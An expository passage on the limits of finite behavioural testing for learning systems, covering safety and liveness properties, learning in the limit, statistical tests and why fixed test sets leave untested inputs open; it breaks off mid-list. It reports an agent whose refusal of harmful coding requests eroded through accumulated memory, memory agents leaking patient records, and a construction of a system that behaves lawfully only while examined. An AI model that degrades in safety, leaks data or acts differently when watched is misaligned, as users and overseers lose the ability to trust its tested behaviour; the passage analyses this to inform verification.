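# What finite behavioural testing can and cannot establish about the long-run behaviour of a learning system

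## Tests, properties and the meanings of "long run"

Behavioural testing examines a system by giving it inputs and judging its outputs. It is the usual way to check a learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters are learning systems, and so are language models, the programs behind chat assistants, which learn from a very large body of text how to continue a text. Such a program has millions or billions of internal numbers that are hard to interpret, so people mostly judge it by trying it out.

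Every test is finite, but people usually want to use it to support claims with no such limit. The University of York's *Verification of the learned model*, guidance for builders of robots and autonomous systems, calls for enough evidence to be confident that a learned model will meet its safety requirements throughout operation, and accepts testing as one way to get it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes behavioural testing as "time-local", meaning that it covers the system as it is now, on a finite evaluation. How far a finite record can support a claim about all inputs and all later times depends on the claim and on what the tester may assume. Explaining how requires a few terms that people tend to blur in everyday speech.

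### Systems, inputs and black-box tests

*A Theory of Black-Box Tests* (Torabi Dashti and Basin, 2020) defines a *system* as anything capable of showing observable behaviour, and gives a vending machine as one example. An *input* is something a user does to the system, such as paying and pressing the button for lemonade. The system's *behaviour* is the whole pattern of outputs it gives for different inputs, which for the vending machine means the drink each button delivers. A *test* applies an input, or a series of them, and compares the output with a standard, as when a customer presses "lemonade" and checks the can. In a *black-box test* the tester uses only inputs and outputs, like a customer who cannot open the machine and look at the racks.

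The *observation window* is the finite set of inputs and time steps on which a tester sees the system behave. A customer who bought three drinks on Monday morning has a window of three button presses, and anything else the customer believes about the machine is inference. *Beyond Pass/Fail* (Rahman and Eisty, 2025) traces this view of testing to the doctoral thesis of the computer scientist Weyuker, who treated a tester as someone trying to work out what a program does from its responses to chosen inputs. According to Torabi Dashti and Basin, a tester can learn from such a sample that the system shows certain behaviours, but not that it shows no others.

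They also warn that testers often assume, without saying so, that the system is deterministic, meaning that it has at most one possible output for each input. Language models usually generate words partly at random. If a vending machine sometimes drops cola when the customer presses "lemonade", one correct can doesn't show that the next will be correct.

### Properties and verifiers

A property is a requirement that a system either meets or does not meet. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, calls a property semantic if it depends only on which outputs the system gives for which inputs, and not on how the system is encoded internally. For a vending machine, "every button delivers the drink on its label" is a semantic property. "The machine contains fewer than a hundred screws" is not semantic, and pressing the buttons cannot show whether it is true.

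The label requirement is also a *pointwise property*, meaning that it holds exactly when the system behaves acceptably on every input. A tester can judge each button by itself, and one wrong button breaks the property for the whole machine. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) adopts this convention for safety requirements, so a violation on one input makes a system unsafe. Many reasonable requirements are not pointwise. For example, "No two buttons deliver the same drink" requires comparing inputs with each other, and "At most one press in a thousand goes wrong" allows some failures. These differences strongly affect what a finite record can confirm or refute.

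A *verifier* is a procedure that examines a system and returns a verdict on whether it has a property. An inspector who puts green stickers on working vending machines is a verifier. The inspector is *sound* if only working machines get stickers, and *complete* if all working machines get them. Either is easy to achieve alone. An inspector who never hands out a sticker is sound. Agarwal describes a procedure that answers "aligned" for every system, which is complete but not sound, since it also passes misaligned systems. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of neural networks, notes that a sound but incomplete verifier sometimes returns "don't know" even though the property holds.

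Verification does not always require testing. Agarwal gives the example of a sorting algorithm. People trust it because someone can prove that it puts every possible list in order, and they would not trust it in the same way if it had only sorted many lists correctly. Such a proof starts from the algorithm's text. A black-box tester does not have the text, and so must add assumptions or settle for a weaker claim.

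### Three meanings of "long run"

People who ask about the long-run behaviour of a system may have quite different situations in mind.

They may mean a *frozen system* that people use a very large number of times. A system is frozen if its input-output behaviour does not change while people test and use it. A pocket calculator is frozen, and so is a released language model whose weights (the internal numbers set by training) are fixed. Time alone does not change how such a system behaves, so the run is long only because users bring more and more inputs, most of which no tester has tried. Under Gumbau Mezquita's definition, a system is static once the function it computes stops changing, even if its code keeps changing. A calculator therefore stays frozen if its manufacturer rewrites its program but every sum comes out as before.

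A model's name can stay the same while the system behind it changes. According to *The next generation of Claude Models*, documentation from Claude's developer, Anthropic, models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms and do not change, while a shorter alias automatically points to the most recent snapshot. Someone who tests an alias in March and uses it in June may therefore be using a different system from the one they tested. Anthropic also notes that identifiers without a date, such as the one for Claude Sonnet 4.6, are pinned to one snapshot, although they look like aliases.

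The second meaning is one very long interaction in which the system keeps a memory. Language models have no memory by default, as *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A chat assistant appears to remember the start of a conversation because the surrounding software resends the earlier messages to the model with each new one. An agent is a language model combined with software that lets it act, for instance by sending email or running code. An agent with persistent memory also stores notes from one task and consults them in later ones, perhaps for months. Its answer to the same request may drift even if the model's weights do not change.

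Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured that drift in a coding agent. The agent worked through three rounds of software problems and distilled strategies from its past attempts. They then gave it requests for harmful code with those strategies in view. The agent refused 99.4% of the requests before the rounds and 54.4% afterwards, while the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. These results come from one agent on one benchmark. Nobody had altered the underlying model, so a test of the model alone would have given the same result before and after.

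The third meaning concerns an *evolving system*, which passes through versions because it keeps learning, its developer retrains it, or it modifies itself. One example is a spam filter that updates every night on the day's mail. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues observe in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that developers adapt deployed language models to particular tasks, update them periodically and increasingly let them adjust while running, yet certify them with a fixed set of black-box probes. Gumbau Mezquita represents an evolving system as a sequence of functions together with a rule that produces each from the one before. Each function is fixed, like any frozen system, but which one the system computes changes over time. A tester therefore always examines a particular version, while a claim about the long run covers versions that may not exist yet.

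An agent with memory can answer the same request differently today than it did last month, so its behaviour changes over time if the input is only the latest request. If the input is everything the agent has received since it started, the rule that turns inputs into answers has stayed the same, and the agent is a frozen system with very long inputs. Retraining changes the rule itself, however the input is defined, unless the training data and training procedure are also counted as part of the system.

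### Why a system with memory needs tests on whole histories

Pressing "lemonade" on the vending machine produces a can if somebody has paid and nothing if nobody has, so a tester who records only the button press gets two results for what looks like the same test. Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996), in *Deterministic Automata*, give a three-state machine in which one can trace this effect by hand. It outputs 0 in states s and p, and 1 in state q. The input letter *a* moves it from s to p, from p to q and from q back to s, and the letter *b* leaves q unchanged. Starting in s, the word *aab* takes the machine through s, p, q and q, which gives the outputs 0011. The same word gives 0100 from p and 1000 from q.

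For such systems the unit of testing is a *history*, meaning the whole sequence of inputs since a known starting point. Hardware engineers have long worked this way. *Testing Sequential Circuits* (Malaiya, 2020) explains that a tester must first put a circuit with memory into a known state, then apply a sequence long enough to trigger the fault and carry the error to an output. A circuit with *n* one-bit memory cells has 2ⁿ possible states, so twenty cells allow 1,048,576. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with their length. With ten possible requests, there are ten histories of length one and a million of length six.

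*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant in a medical practice that stores notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment over several months. When Patient B, who is also diabetic, asks about medication, the assistant retrieves A's records and copies them into its reply. B's question is harmless, and an assistant with an empty memory would have had nothing to leak. A test that puts each question to a fresh copy of the assistant would therefore miss the failure. The order of the stored interactions can also matter. When the researchers shuffled them, the rate of violations fell substantially for one memory design that arranges its records in a tree, but several other designs still grew worse as memory accumulated.

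### Tests that change the system, and what a reset solves

A test is an input, so a system with memory may keep it. An agent can save the tester's question in its notes, and a spam filter that learns from every message also learns from the test messages.

This can also happen in a system that does not learn. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* recounts thought experiments by the mathematician Edward Moore, who showed in 1956 that for some machines a tester can tell any two states apart, yet no experiment on a single copy is guaranteed to reveal which state it started in. One example is a lamp with two buttons and four internal states. The lamp is lit in state D and dark in A, B and C. The left button takes A and C to D, and takes B to A. The right button takes A and B to C, and takes C to D. From D, either button leads to B. Suppose the lamp starts dark and the tester presses left. If it lights up,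 it started in A or C, but it is now in D either way, so no later press can show which. If the tester presses right first instead, A and B both lead to C, and the tester can no longer tell those two apart.

A tester with two copies in the same starting state can avoid this difficulty by pressing left on one and right on the other, then comparing the results. A *reset*, which returns a system to a known state, allows the same comparison on a single machine. For software, this often means saving the weights and memory and reloading them. Resets make the order of the tests irrelevant and let a tester try many alternative histories instead of seeing only one history and its initial segments.

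Al-Tawaha and colleagues built their method on this. They reset an agent, replayed the first part of a stream of interactions to fill its memory, and then asked it 40 fixed questions in read-only mode, so that the questions did not change the memory. They repeated this with 200 more interactions each time, and compared the answers with those of a copy that had no memory. On artificial office records, the rate of violations due to memory rose to roughly 30–50% for designs that search widely through old material, and mostly stayed at 10–20% for a design that favours recent items. These rates apply to the chosen questions and do not estimate how often ordinary requests go wrong. The comparison with a copy that had no memory was needed because violations can also increase over time for other reasons. On a real mailbox from the energy company Enron, covering the months leading up to its collapse,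 violations accumulated for agents both with and without memory because the emails themselves had become more sensitive.

Resets have limits even when testing much simpler machines. Hierons notes in *Using a Minimal Number of Resets when Testing* that some systems are hard to reset, and that each reset cuts a long test into shorter ones and so may hide faults that only a long sequence would expose. Suppose an assistant answers well for its first 1,000 requests after starting and badly after that. A tester who resets it after every 100 requests can make ten million requests without seeing a bad answer. A reset also restores only what the tester saved. If the agent has left a note in a file outside the saved memory, the next trial starts from a different state. The deployed copy will also build up its own history, which the tester could not replay because it had not happened yet.

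### The numbered requests

An assistant that receives an endless sequence of requests, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, can illustrate all of this. Listing all possible texts by length, and alphabetically within each length, gives every possible request exactly one number. The assistant is deterministic, and a reliable judge marks each answer as acceptable or not. The pointwise property of interest is that every answer is acceptable.

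If the assistant is frozen and keeps no memory, its behaviour can be written as a single endless row of verdicts, one for each request. If it keeps a memory, each verdict applies to a history of requests, so request 7 on a fresh start and request 7 after request 4 are separate cases. The finite histories can also be numbered in one list, so a single row is still enough, but it has far more entries for the same number of requests. If the assistant evolves, each version has its own row.

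| | Request 0 | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 0 | acceptable | acceptable | acceptable | ? | ? | … |
| Version 1 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | … |
| Version 2 | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | … |

In this table the tester has put requests 0, 1 and 2 to version 0, so the observation window is those three cells. Even if the tester filled three million cells, there would still be infinitely many to the right, and infinitely many rows below if the assistant keeps changing. The question is what we can justifiably believe about the untested cells from a finite number marked "acceptable", and what else we would have to know about the assistant, or about how the tester picked the requests, to justify believing more.

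## Which long-run claims a finite record can confirm or refute

Suppose a tester puts requests 0, 1, 2 and so on to the frozen assistant in order, writing A for each acceptable answer and F for each failure. If the testing never stopped, it would produce an infinite record such as AAFAAA…. The tester only ever has a beginning of that record. A beginning can confirm or refute some claims about the whole record, but other claims remain undecided however long the beginning is.

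To make this precise, computer scientists treat a claim as the set of infinite records for which it is true. "Never fails" is the set whose only member is AAAA…, and "fails at some time" contains every other record. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) describes computer programs this way. An execution is an infinite sequence of states (if the program stops, its last state repeats forever), a property is a set of such sequences, and a program has the property if all its executions belong to the set.

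The beginning of a record confirms a claim if the claim is true for every possible continuation, and refutes it if the claim is true for none. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a beginning definitive if it makes a claim's truth inevitable, and discuss a logic with three verdicts: true, false and "?". A verdict of true or false is permanent, because every continuation of a longer beginning also continues the shorter one. The verdict on a compound claim does not always follow from the verdicts on its parts. Before the first request, "the assistant will fail at some time" and "the assistant will give an acceptable answer at some time" both get "?", but "one or the other will happen" already gets "true".

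### Safety and liveness

Informally, a safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider gave the definition of liveness that is now standard, alongside a formal definition of safety:

- P is a *safety property* if every record outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Such a beginning is a *bad prefix*.
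- P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P.

"Never fails" is a safety property, since any record that breaks it has a bad prefix ending at the first F. "Fails at some time" is a liveness property, because after any number of acceptable answers an F may still come. (The "good thing" here is a failure. The words are technical, and a safety property need not have anything to do with harm.)

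Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, lists examples that show how much the wording of a requirement matters. "Every request eventually receives a response" is a liveness property, and no test can refute it because the response might still arrive after any wait. "Every request receives a response at the next step" is a safety property, which a single late response refutes. A tester can make a requirement like the first testable by adding a deadline, but the new requirement is stricter than the original.

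Alpern and Schneider also describe the two classes geometrically, treating two records as close if they share a long beginning. Safety properties are the *closed* sets, which contain every record that their members come arbitrarily close to. Liveness properties are the *dense* sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every record. "Fails at some time" is not closed, because the records FAAA…, AFAA…, AAFA… and so on all fail once but come ever closer to AAAA…, which never fails.

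Their main theorem is that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the set of records whose every beginning has some continuation in P. S contains P, and it is a safety property because any record outside S has a beginning with no continuation in P, and every record with that beginning is also outside S. Let L consist of all records in P together with all records outside S. A record in both S and L must be in P, so the intersection of S and L is exactly P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L. Amjad and colleagues later gave a different proof of the theorem and checked it with the proof assistant Isabelle.

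If P is "the assistant fails exactly once", its safety part S is "the assistant fails at most once" and its liveness part L is "the assistant fails at least once". Two failures refute S, but no finite record can refute L, because the first failure could still come after the record ends.

A testable claim can be split into untestable parts. Alpern and Schneider also show that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two possible states. For instance, "never fails" is equivalent to "fails only finitely often" and "either never fails or, from some point on, always fails" taken together. No finite record can refute either part alone, but a single F refutes their conjunction.

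### When more watching cannot help

Engineers who monitor running systems want to know whether to keep watching. They call a beginning *ugly* if no finite extension would confirm or refute the claim. *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains that a claim with an ugly beginning is *non-monitorable*. "Never fails" has no ugly beginnings, because after AAAA one more letter could still refute it. For "fails only finitely often", every beginning is ugly, including the empty one, so the monitor would output "?" for ever.

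The observer's knowledge of the system determines which continuations of a record count as possible. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, gives the example of a system that runs normally for an unknown time, emits exactly one of two signals, *r* or *e*, where *e* marks an error, and then runs normally forever. An observer who knows this and sees *r* can conclude that no error will ever occur. Without that knowledge, no finite record could confirm this, because an *e* might still follow.

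*Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves that, for a broad class of properties that some robots have and others lack, no tester can always be right after a finite time, even one who reads the program and chooses the inputs. Suppose the property is obeying traffic law, and that a parked car obeys it. The paper's construction then gives a car that stays parked while the tester examines it and afterwards makes the verdict wrong. If the verdict is "lawful", the car drives off and breaks the law, and if it is "unlawful", the car stays parked for ever. The construction needs a car that can find out the verdict, so it doesn't work against a tester who keeps the verdict secret. Even then, a black-box tester can be wrong, because a car may stay parked for longer than anyone watches before it breaks the law.

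### Getting the answer right eventually

A tester need not demand certainty by a known time. In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold began to study methods whose answers may change as evidence comes in, and the philosopher Kevin Kelly later developed this work into a general theory of inquiry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) calls a claim *verifiable* if, whenever it is true, some finite beginning of the record confirms it. A claim is *refutable* if, whenever it is false, some finite beginning refutes it, and *decidable* if it is both verifiable and refutable. The refutable claims are exactly the safety properties. The verifiable claims are the negations of the refutable ones, and they are not the same as the liveness properties. For example, "fails only finitely often" is a liveness property, but no finite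 record confirms it.

Each term has a weaker version, in which the tester announces "yes" or "no" after every request and may change the answer at any time.

- A claim is *decidable in the limit* if some method changes its answer only finitely often on every record and ends on the right one.
- It is *verifiable in the limit* if some method settles on "yes" exactly when the claim is true. When the claim is false, the method may go back and forth for ever.
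- It is *refutable in the limit* if some method settles on "no" exactly when the claim is false.

The claim that the assistant never fails is decidable in the limit, because a tester who says "yes" until the first failure and "no" from then on changes the answer at most once and ends up right. If the assistant never fails, the tester is right from the start but never finds out that the answer is final.

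| Claim about the assistant | What would confirm it | What would refute it | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure in the first 1,000 requests | 1,000 acceptable answers | A failure among them | Decidable |
| Never fails | Nothing finite | One failure | Decidable |
| Fails at some time | One failure | Nothing finite | Decidable |
| Fails only finitely often | Nothing finite | Nothing finite | Verifiable only |
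| Long-run share of failures is at most 1% | Nothing finite | Nothing finite | Neither verifiable nor refutable |

A long-standing objection, which the encyclopedia credits to Salmon, is that success in the limit is compatible with any behaviour in the short run. A tester could predict "it will fail" through a million acceptable answers, then switch to "never fails", and still count as reliable. The usual reply is to also require the tester to change predictions as few times as possible. A tester who starts with "it will fail" must eventually switch if the acceptable answers continue, and must switch again if a failure follows. A tester who starts with "never fails" has to switch at most once. This is a reason to prefer "never fails" while the record is clean, but it doesn't make that prediction probable, and somebody deciding whether to deploy the assistant usually needs a probability.

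### Why "fails only finitely often" is only half decidable

To verify this claim in the limit, the tester says "yes" after each acceptable answer and "no" after each failure. If the system fails only finitely many times, the tester eventually says only "yes". If it fails infinitely often, the tester keeps returning to "no" and never settles on "yes".

No method decides the claim in the limit. Suppose one did, and an opponent wrote the record while watching its output. The opponent starts with a failure and then supplies acceptable answers until the method outputs "yes". The method must eventually do so, because if the acceptable answers continued forever, the record would contain only one failure and "yes" would be correct. The opponent then inserts another failure, waits for the next "yes", and repeats this forever. The finished record contains infinitely many failures, so the right answer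 is "no", yet the method has output "yes" infinitely often. For the rule "say yes after three acceptable answers in a row", the opponent's record is FAAAFAAAFAAA….

Genin and Kelly (2017), in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability*, state that in spaces like this one a claim is verifiable in the limit exactly when it is a countable union of closed sets, which means a list of refutable claims joined by "or". "Fails only finitely often" is verifiable in the limit because it means "at most 0 failures, or at most 1, or at most 2, …", and each claim on that list is refutable. It is not decidable in the limit, because its negation, "fails infinitely often", would also need such a list and has none.

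An assumption can make a question decidable in the limit. The encyclopedia's example is a choice between "all but finitely many swans are white" and "all but finitely many are black", given that one of them is true. Likewise, if the tester knows that the assistant will eventually either stop failing or fail every time, repeating the latest verdict decides the question in the limit, because the assumption rules out the opponent's record.

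The claim about a 1% share is that for any margin, however small, the share of failures so far eventually stays below 1% plus that margin. This claim is harder still, because no method can verify or refute it in the limit. To defeat a method for verifying it, an opponent spaces the failures so that the running share approaches 2%. If the record continued this way, the claim would be false, so the method must output "no" at some point. The opponent then aims for 1.5% until the share is close to it and the method has output another "no", then for 1.25%, and so on. The share converges to 1%, which makes the claim true, but the method outputs "no" infinitely often. To defeat a method for refuting the claim, the opponent gives acceptable answers until the method outputs "yes", then failures until the running share passes 2%, and repeats. The claim is then false, but the method keeps returning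 to "yes".

The long-run share of failures also depends on the order of the requests. If the assistant fails on requests 1, 10, 100 and so on, the share is zero, but if a user reorders the same requests so that failures alternate with successes, it is 50%. Order doesn't affect whether the assistant never fails or fails only finitely often, as long as each request comes up once.

### Tail properties and learners that settle down

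Changing finitely many verdicts never affects whether "fails only finitely often" or the claim about the long-run share is true. Claims like this are called *tail properties*. If a tail property is true of some records and false of others, no finite record can confirm or refute it. To see why, take one record where it is true and another where it is false, and replace the first *n* verdicts of both with any beginning of length *n*. The property is still true of one and false of the other, so that beginning is compatible with the property being true and with it being false.

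Convergence is a tail property. Under the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Basic Formal Definitions*, a method converges to a hypothesis if, from some time on, it always outputs that hypothesis. A learner that outputs numbers converges if those numbers approach a fixed value.

Suppose two spam filters estimate what share of the mail is spam, and the mail alternates between days of only spam (value 1) and days of none (value 0). Filter A reports the average of all days so far, which approaches 1/2. Filter B does the same for a million days, then starts moving its estimate halfway towards each new day's value. Its estimate ends up swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, because halfway from 2/3 to 0 is 1/3, and halfway from 1/3 to 1 is 2/3. The filters give identical estimates for the first million days, but only A converges. A tester who can read the update rules can see this difference on the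 first day.

Instability at the start is equally inconclusive. A filter could swing for a million days and then switch to averaging. Likewise, the three rounds that Shao and colleagues observed cannot show whether their coding agent's refusal rate would eventually settle.

### What probability assumptions add

The opponents in these proofs could arrange the record as they liked. Suppose instead that the assistant is frozen and the tester draws each request independently from one fixed distribution. The *failure rate* is the probability that the assistant fails on a request drawn this way. By the strong law of large numbers, the observed share of failures approaches the failure rate with probability one as the number of requests grows. The records that defeated the tester are therefore still possible, but together they have probability zero.

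Random samples rarely refute anything outright, since even an assistant with a failure rate of 1% could fail a thousand times in a row. Genin and Kelly therefore replace certainty with a bound on error. They call a claim statistically verifiable if, for every error level α above zero, there is a test that announces the claim with probability at most α at every sample size when it is false, and with probability approaching 100% as the sample grows when it is true. They prove that, under mild conditions, the statistically verifiable claims are exactly the open sets in a suitable topology on probability distributions. "The failure rate is above 1%" is open, because any rate above 1% stays above 1% after a small enough change. Its negation, "at most 1%", is therefore statistically refutable, although the corresponding claim about an arbitrary record was not refutable even in the limit.

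Their proof contains an explicit test for "the rate is above *b*". After *n* draws, announce it if the share of failures is at least *b* + *t*, where

*t* = √( ln(π²*n*² / 6α) / 2*n* ).

Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample share is likely to stray from the true rate, bounds the chance of a wrong announcement after *n* draws by 6α/(π²*n*²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these bounds add up to α over all sample sizes. The tester can therefore check the results after every draw with at most an α chance of ever making a wrong announcement. With *b* = 1% and α = 5%, the test requires a failure share of about 10.3% after 1,000 draws, 4.3% after 10,000 and 1.4% after a million.

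The claim that the rate is exactly 1% is refutable but not verifiable in this sense. At any given sample size, a rate very slightly above 1% produces nearly the same samples, so a test that usually accepts the claim when it is true would also usually accept it when it is slightly wrong.

If the tester may change the answer, even exact values come within reach. Cover (1973), in *On Determining the Irrationality of the Mean of a Random Variable*, gave a test for whether an unknown mean belongs to any chosen list of numbers, such as all fractions. This looks hopeless at first, because every interval around a sample average contains infinitely many fractions and infinitely many other numbers. The test works as follows:

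1. At certain times, spaced further and further apart, draw an interval around the sample average. The intervals shrink, but slowly enough that with probability one they miss the true mean only finitely often.
2. Find the first number on the list that lies in the interval.
3. If it comes early enough on the list, below a limit that grows over time, announce that the mean is this number. Otherwise announce that the mean is not on the list.

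If the mean is the 18th number on the list, the interval eventually excludes the 17 before it, and the answer stays right from then on. If the mean is not on the list, the first listed number inside the interval usually falls further and further down the list and eventually passes the limit. The test may fail for some means that are not on the list, but these form a set of total length zero. For every other mean, the test makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability one.

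Cover also ran a version on numbers revealed digit by digit. After five digits of π/10 = 0.31415926…, the test wrongly classifies the number as rational, because the fairly simple fraction 71/226 has the same first five digits. After nine digits, it correctly classifies the number as irrational. It misclassifies 1/7 after one digit but classifies it correctly after five. Cover points out that nobody ever learns that the test has already made its last mistake.

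*A Finite Memory Test of the Irrationality of the Parameter* (1975) describes a coin-flip version of Cover's test that uses only eight memory states. Kulkarni and Zeitouni (1990) extended Cover's result to some uncountable sets of means.

A test is useful in practice only if a computer can carry it out. *Computability Limits of Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Leshem, 2026) shows that a computable test can settle whether a rational mean belongs to a set A of fractions, with finitely many errors, exactly when membership in A is *limit computable*. This means that, with the fractions numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a program can keep guessing whether fraction number *i* is in A, and for each *i* it changes its guess only finitely often and ends on the right one.

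If a guessing program exists, the tester can run Cover's test to identify the fraction and pass its number to the program. Both eventually settle, so the combined answer does too. Conversely, if a computable test exists, we can give it the data *q*, *q*, *q*, …, where *q* is fraction number *i*. The mean of these data is *q*, so the test's successive answers are guesses about *i* that eventually settle on the truth. Pass/fail verdicts cannot all equal a fraction such as 1/3, but we can instead compute the exact probability that the test answers "yes" after *n* verdicts with failure rate *q*, and guess "yes" if that probability is above one half.

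Leshem's example uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm can answer it for all programs. Let A contain fraction number *i* exactly when program number *i* stops. Once Cover's test has settled on *i*, the tester runs program *i* for longer and longer, answering "no" until the program stops and "yes" afterwards. The answer is eventually right. If A instead contains fraction number *i* exactly when program *i* stops on every input, membership is not limit computable. By Leshem's theorem, every computable test then fails for some rational mean, however much data it receives.

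## Why passing a fixed test set leaves the untested inputs open

Methods that eventually get the answer right need an endless supply of requests. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant usually has a *fixed test set* instead, a finite collection of tests that stays the same. Even if the assistant is frozen, keeps no memory and passes every test, its answers to all other requests could still be anything.

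### Changing one answer

Let *f* be a system that answers every input acceptably, and let T be the fixed test set.

1. Pick an input *x* that is not in T.
2. Make a copy *g* of the system that gives the same answers as *f* except on *x*, where it gives an unacceptable one.
3. Put the tests in T to both systems. All the answers match, because *x* is not among the tests.
4. A black-box verifier that uses only T has nothing else to go on, so it returns the same verdict on *f* and *g*.
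5. If it certifies both, it has certified *g*, which lacks the property. A sound verifier must therefore refuse both, and since *f* has the property, the verifier is incomplete.

These steps work for any correct system *f*, so a sound verifier of this kind can never certify any system.

A system that passes every test but fails on other inputs need not be strange. Suppose a system receives two bits and should output 1 only if both are 1. A tester tries 00, 01 and 10 and correctly gets 0 each time. A system that always outputs 0 would also pass, and it is simpler than the correct one. With ten possible inputs, two possible outputs and seven inputs tested, 2³ = 8 systems pass every test, and only one of them is correct on the other three inputs. The chance that a passing system is correct is not necessarily one in eight, because the eight systems may not be equally likely.

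Choosing each test input based on earlier answers does not help. A verifier that does this still tries only finitely many inputs on *f*, so we can make a copy of *f* that differs only on an input outside that list. The copy gives the same answers at every step, so the verifier tries the same inputs and never reaches the changed one. For an assistant with memory, *x* is a whole history of requests, and there is always a history longer than any in the test set.

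The argument holds only if the tester regards *g* as possible. A tester who can rule out such copies in advance may be able to settle the question with finitely many tests.

### Dijkstra's multiplier

Dijkstra (1970) made a similar point in *Notes on Structured Programming* about a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit numbers. There are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its lifetime, but its users needed every one to be right because they did not know in advance which ones they would ask for. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none follows from this argument.

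Some systems are small enough to test completely. A multiplier for 4-bit numbers has only 256 possible input pairs. For 27-bit numbers there are 2⁵⁴ pairs, which a tester could get through in about seven months at a billion multiplications per second. At the same rate, testing every pair of 64-bit numbers would take about 10²² years.

Dijkstra concluded that people must stop treating such mechanisms as black boxes. In *Concern for Correctness as a Guiding Principle for Program Composition* (1970), he explains that a program's internal structure can show that if certain cases work, all the others must work too. Reasoning then replaces most, and sometimes all, of the tests.

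### One extra gate is enough

A learning system needs little to be able to change a single answer without changing the others, as Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) show in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*. They ask how many inputs with their correct outputs a tester needs to rule out every incorrect system in a given class.

A threshold circuit, a network of gates that each output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set level, is a simple example. Take any such circuit with *n* input bits, and suppose the tester must rule out faulty circuits with one more gate. The extra gate can recognise a chosen pattern in *t* of the input bits, and a large weight on its connection to the output gate then overrides the circuit's answer whenever that pattern occurs. Each of the 2ᵗ patterns gives a different faulty circuit.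 No two of them fail on the same input, so each test can expose at most one, and the tester needs at least 2ᵗ tests. Since *t* can be as large as *n*, the tester has to try every input, which means 1,048,576 tests for 20 bits.

They prove the same bound for a simplified transformer, the type of network behind most language models. In this case, the enlarged class allows one more attention head (a component that gathers information from other positions in the text) and six more numbers at each position. Tolerating a small percentage of errors can reduce the number of tests needed, but many failures may remain. In the 20-bit example, one per cent of the inputs is more than 10,000.

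These proofs show that the class contains faulty systems, but they don't show that training produces them. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis therefore also trained transformers to recognise correct binary additions. The models made no errors in extensive training and validation checks, but some failed on a larger test set, often on different inputs from one another.

### Agarwal's threshold classifiers

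Agarwal illustrates the limits of testing with an even simpler class of systems. Each system takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if *x* is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. A system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of the range, so θ must be at most 0.05. Alignment here is not a pointwise property, because an aligned system can output 0 on some inputs. The system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and the one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between 0.04 and 0.06, so a tester who tries none of those inputs cannot tell them apart.

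Agarwal turns this into a lower bound on how many aligned systems a sound verifier must wrongly reject. The *n* inputs the verifier tries divide the range into *n* + 1 intervals. Their lengths add up to 1, so at least one interval has a length of 1/(*n* + 1) or more. All systems with thresholds strictly inside that interval give the same answers. If the boundary between aligned and misaligned systems is at the interval's midpoint, the verifier must reject all of these systems, including the aligned ones in the lower half, whose thresholds cover a length of at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)). With nine inputs at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and the boundary at 0.05, it must reject every aligned system.

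This bound depends on placing the boundary after the verifier has chosen its inputs. A tester normally knows what "aligned" means beforehand. If the boundary is 0.05, the tester can try *x* = 0.05, where the system with θ = 0.04 outputs 1 and the one with θ = 0.06 outputs 0. An output of 1 proves that θ is below 0.05, so the system is aligned, while an output of 0 proves that θ is 0.05 or more. The only aligned system that a sound verifier must still refuse to certify is the one with θ = 0.05, because no finite number of further tests can separate it from all systems with slightly higher thresholds. If the definition required θ to be below 0.05, this one test would decide every case.

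Knowing the boundary helps so much because a single number describes each system. Suppose instead the class contains every function that assigns 0 or 1 to each input in the range. One system outputs 1 everywhere, while another outputs 1 on the *n* tested inputs and 0 everywhere else, so it is about as far from aligned as possible. The tests cannot tell these two apart, even if the tester knows the 95% requirement in advance.

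Agarwal's general theorem about finite testing has a related gap. It assumes that for any finite test set, two systems exist that give the same answers but have different alignment scores. The proof then treats one as aligned and the other as misaligned. But the systems with θ = 0.02 and θ = 0.03 are both aligned, even though their scores are 0.98 and 0.97. The proof needs the stronger assumption that the two systems lie on opposite sides of the boundary, as *f* and *g* do.

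Agarwal combines this theorem with another about computation to obtain a trilemma. No verifier can be sound, complete and *tractable*, which means that its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the system. Any two of these are possible together:

- Exact solvers are sound and complete for some requirements on neural networks, but they can take exponential time.
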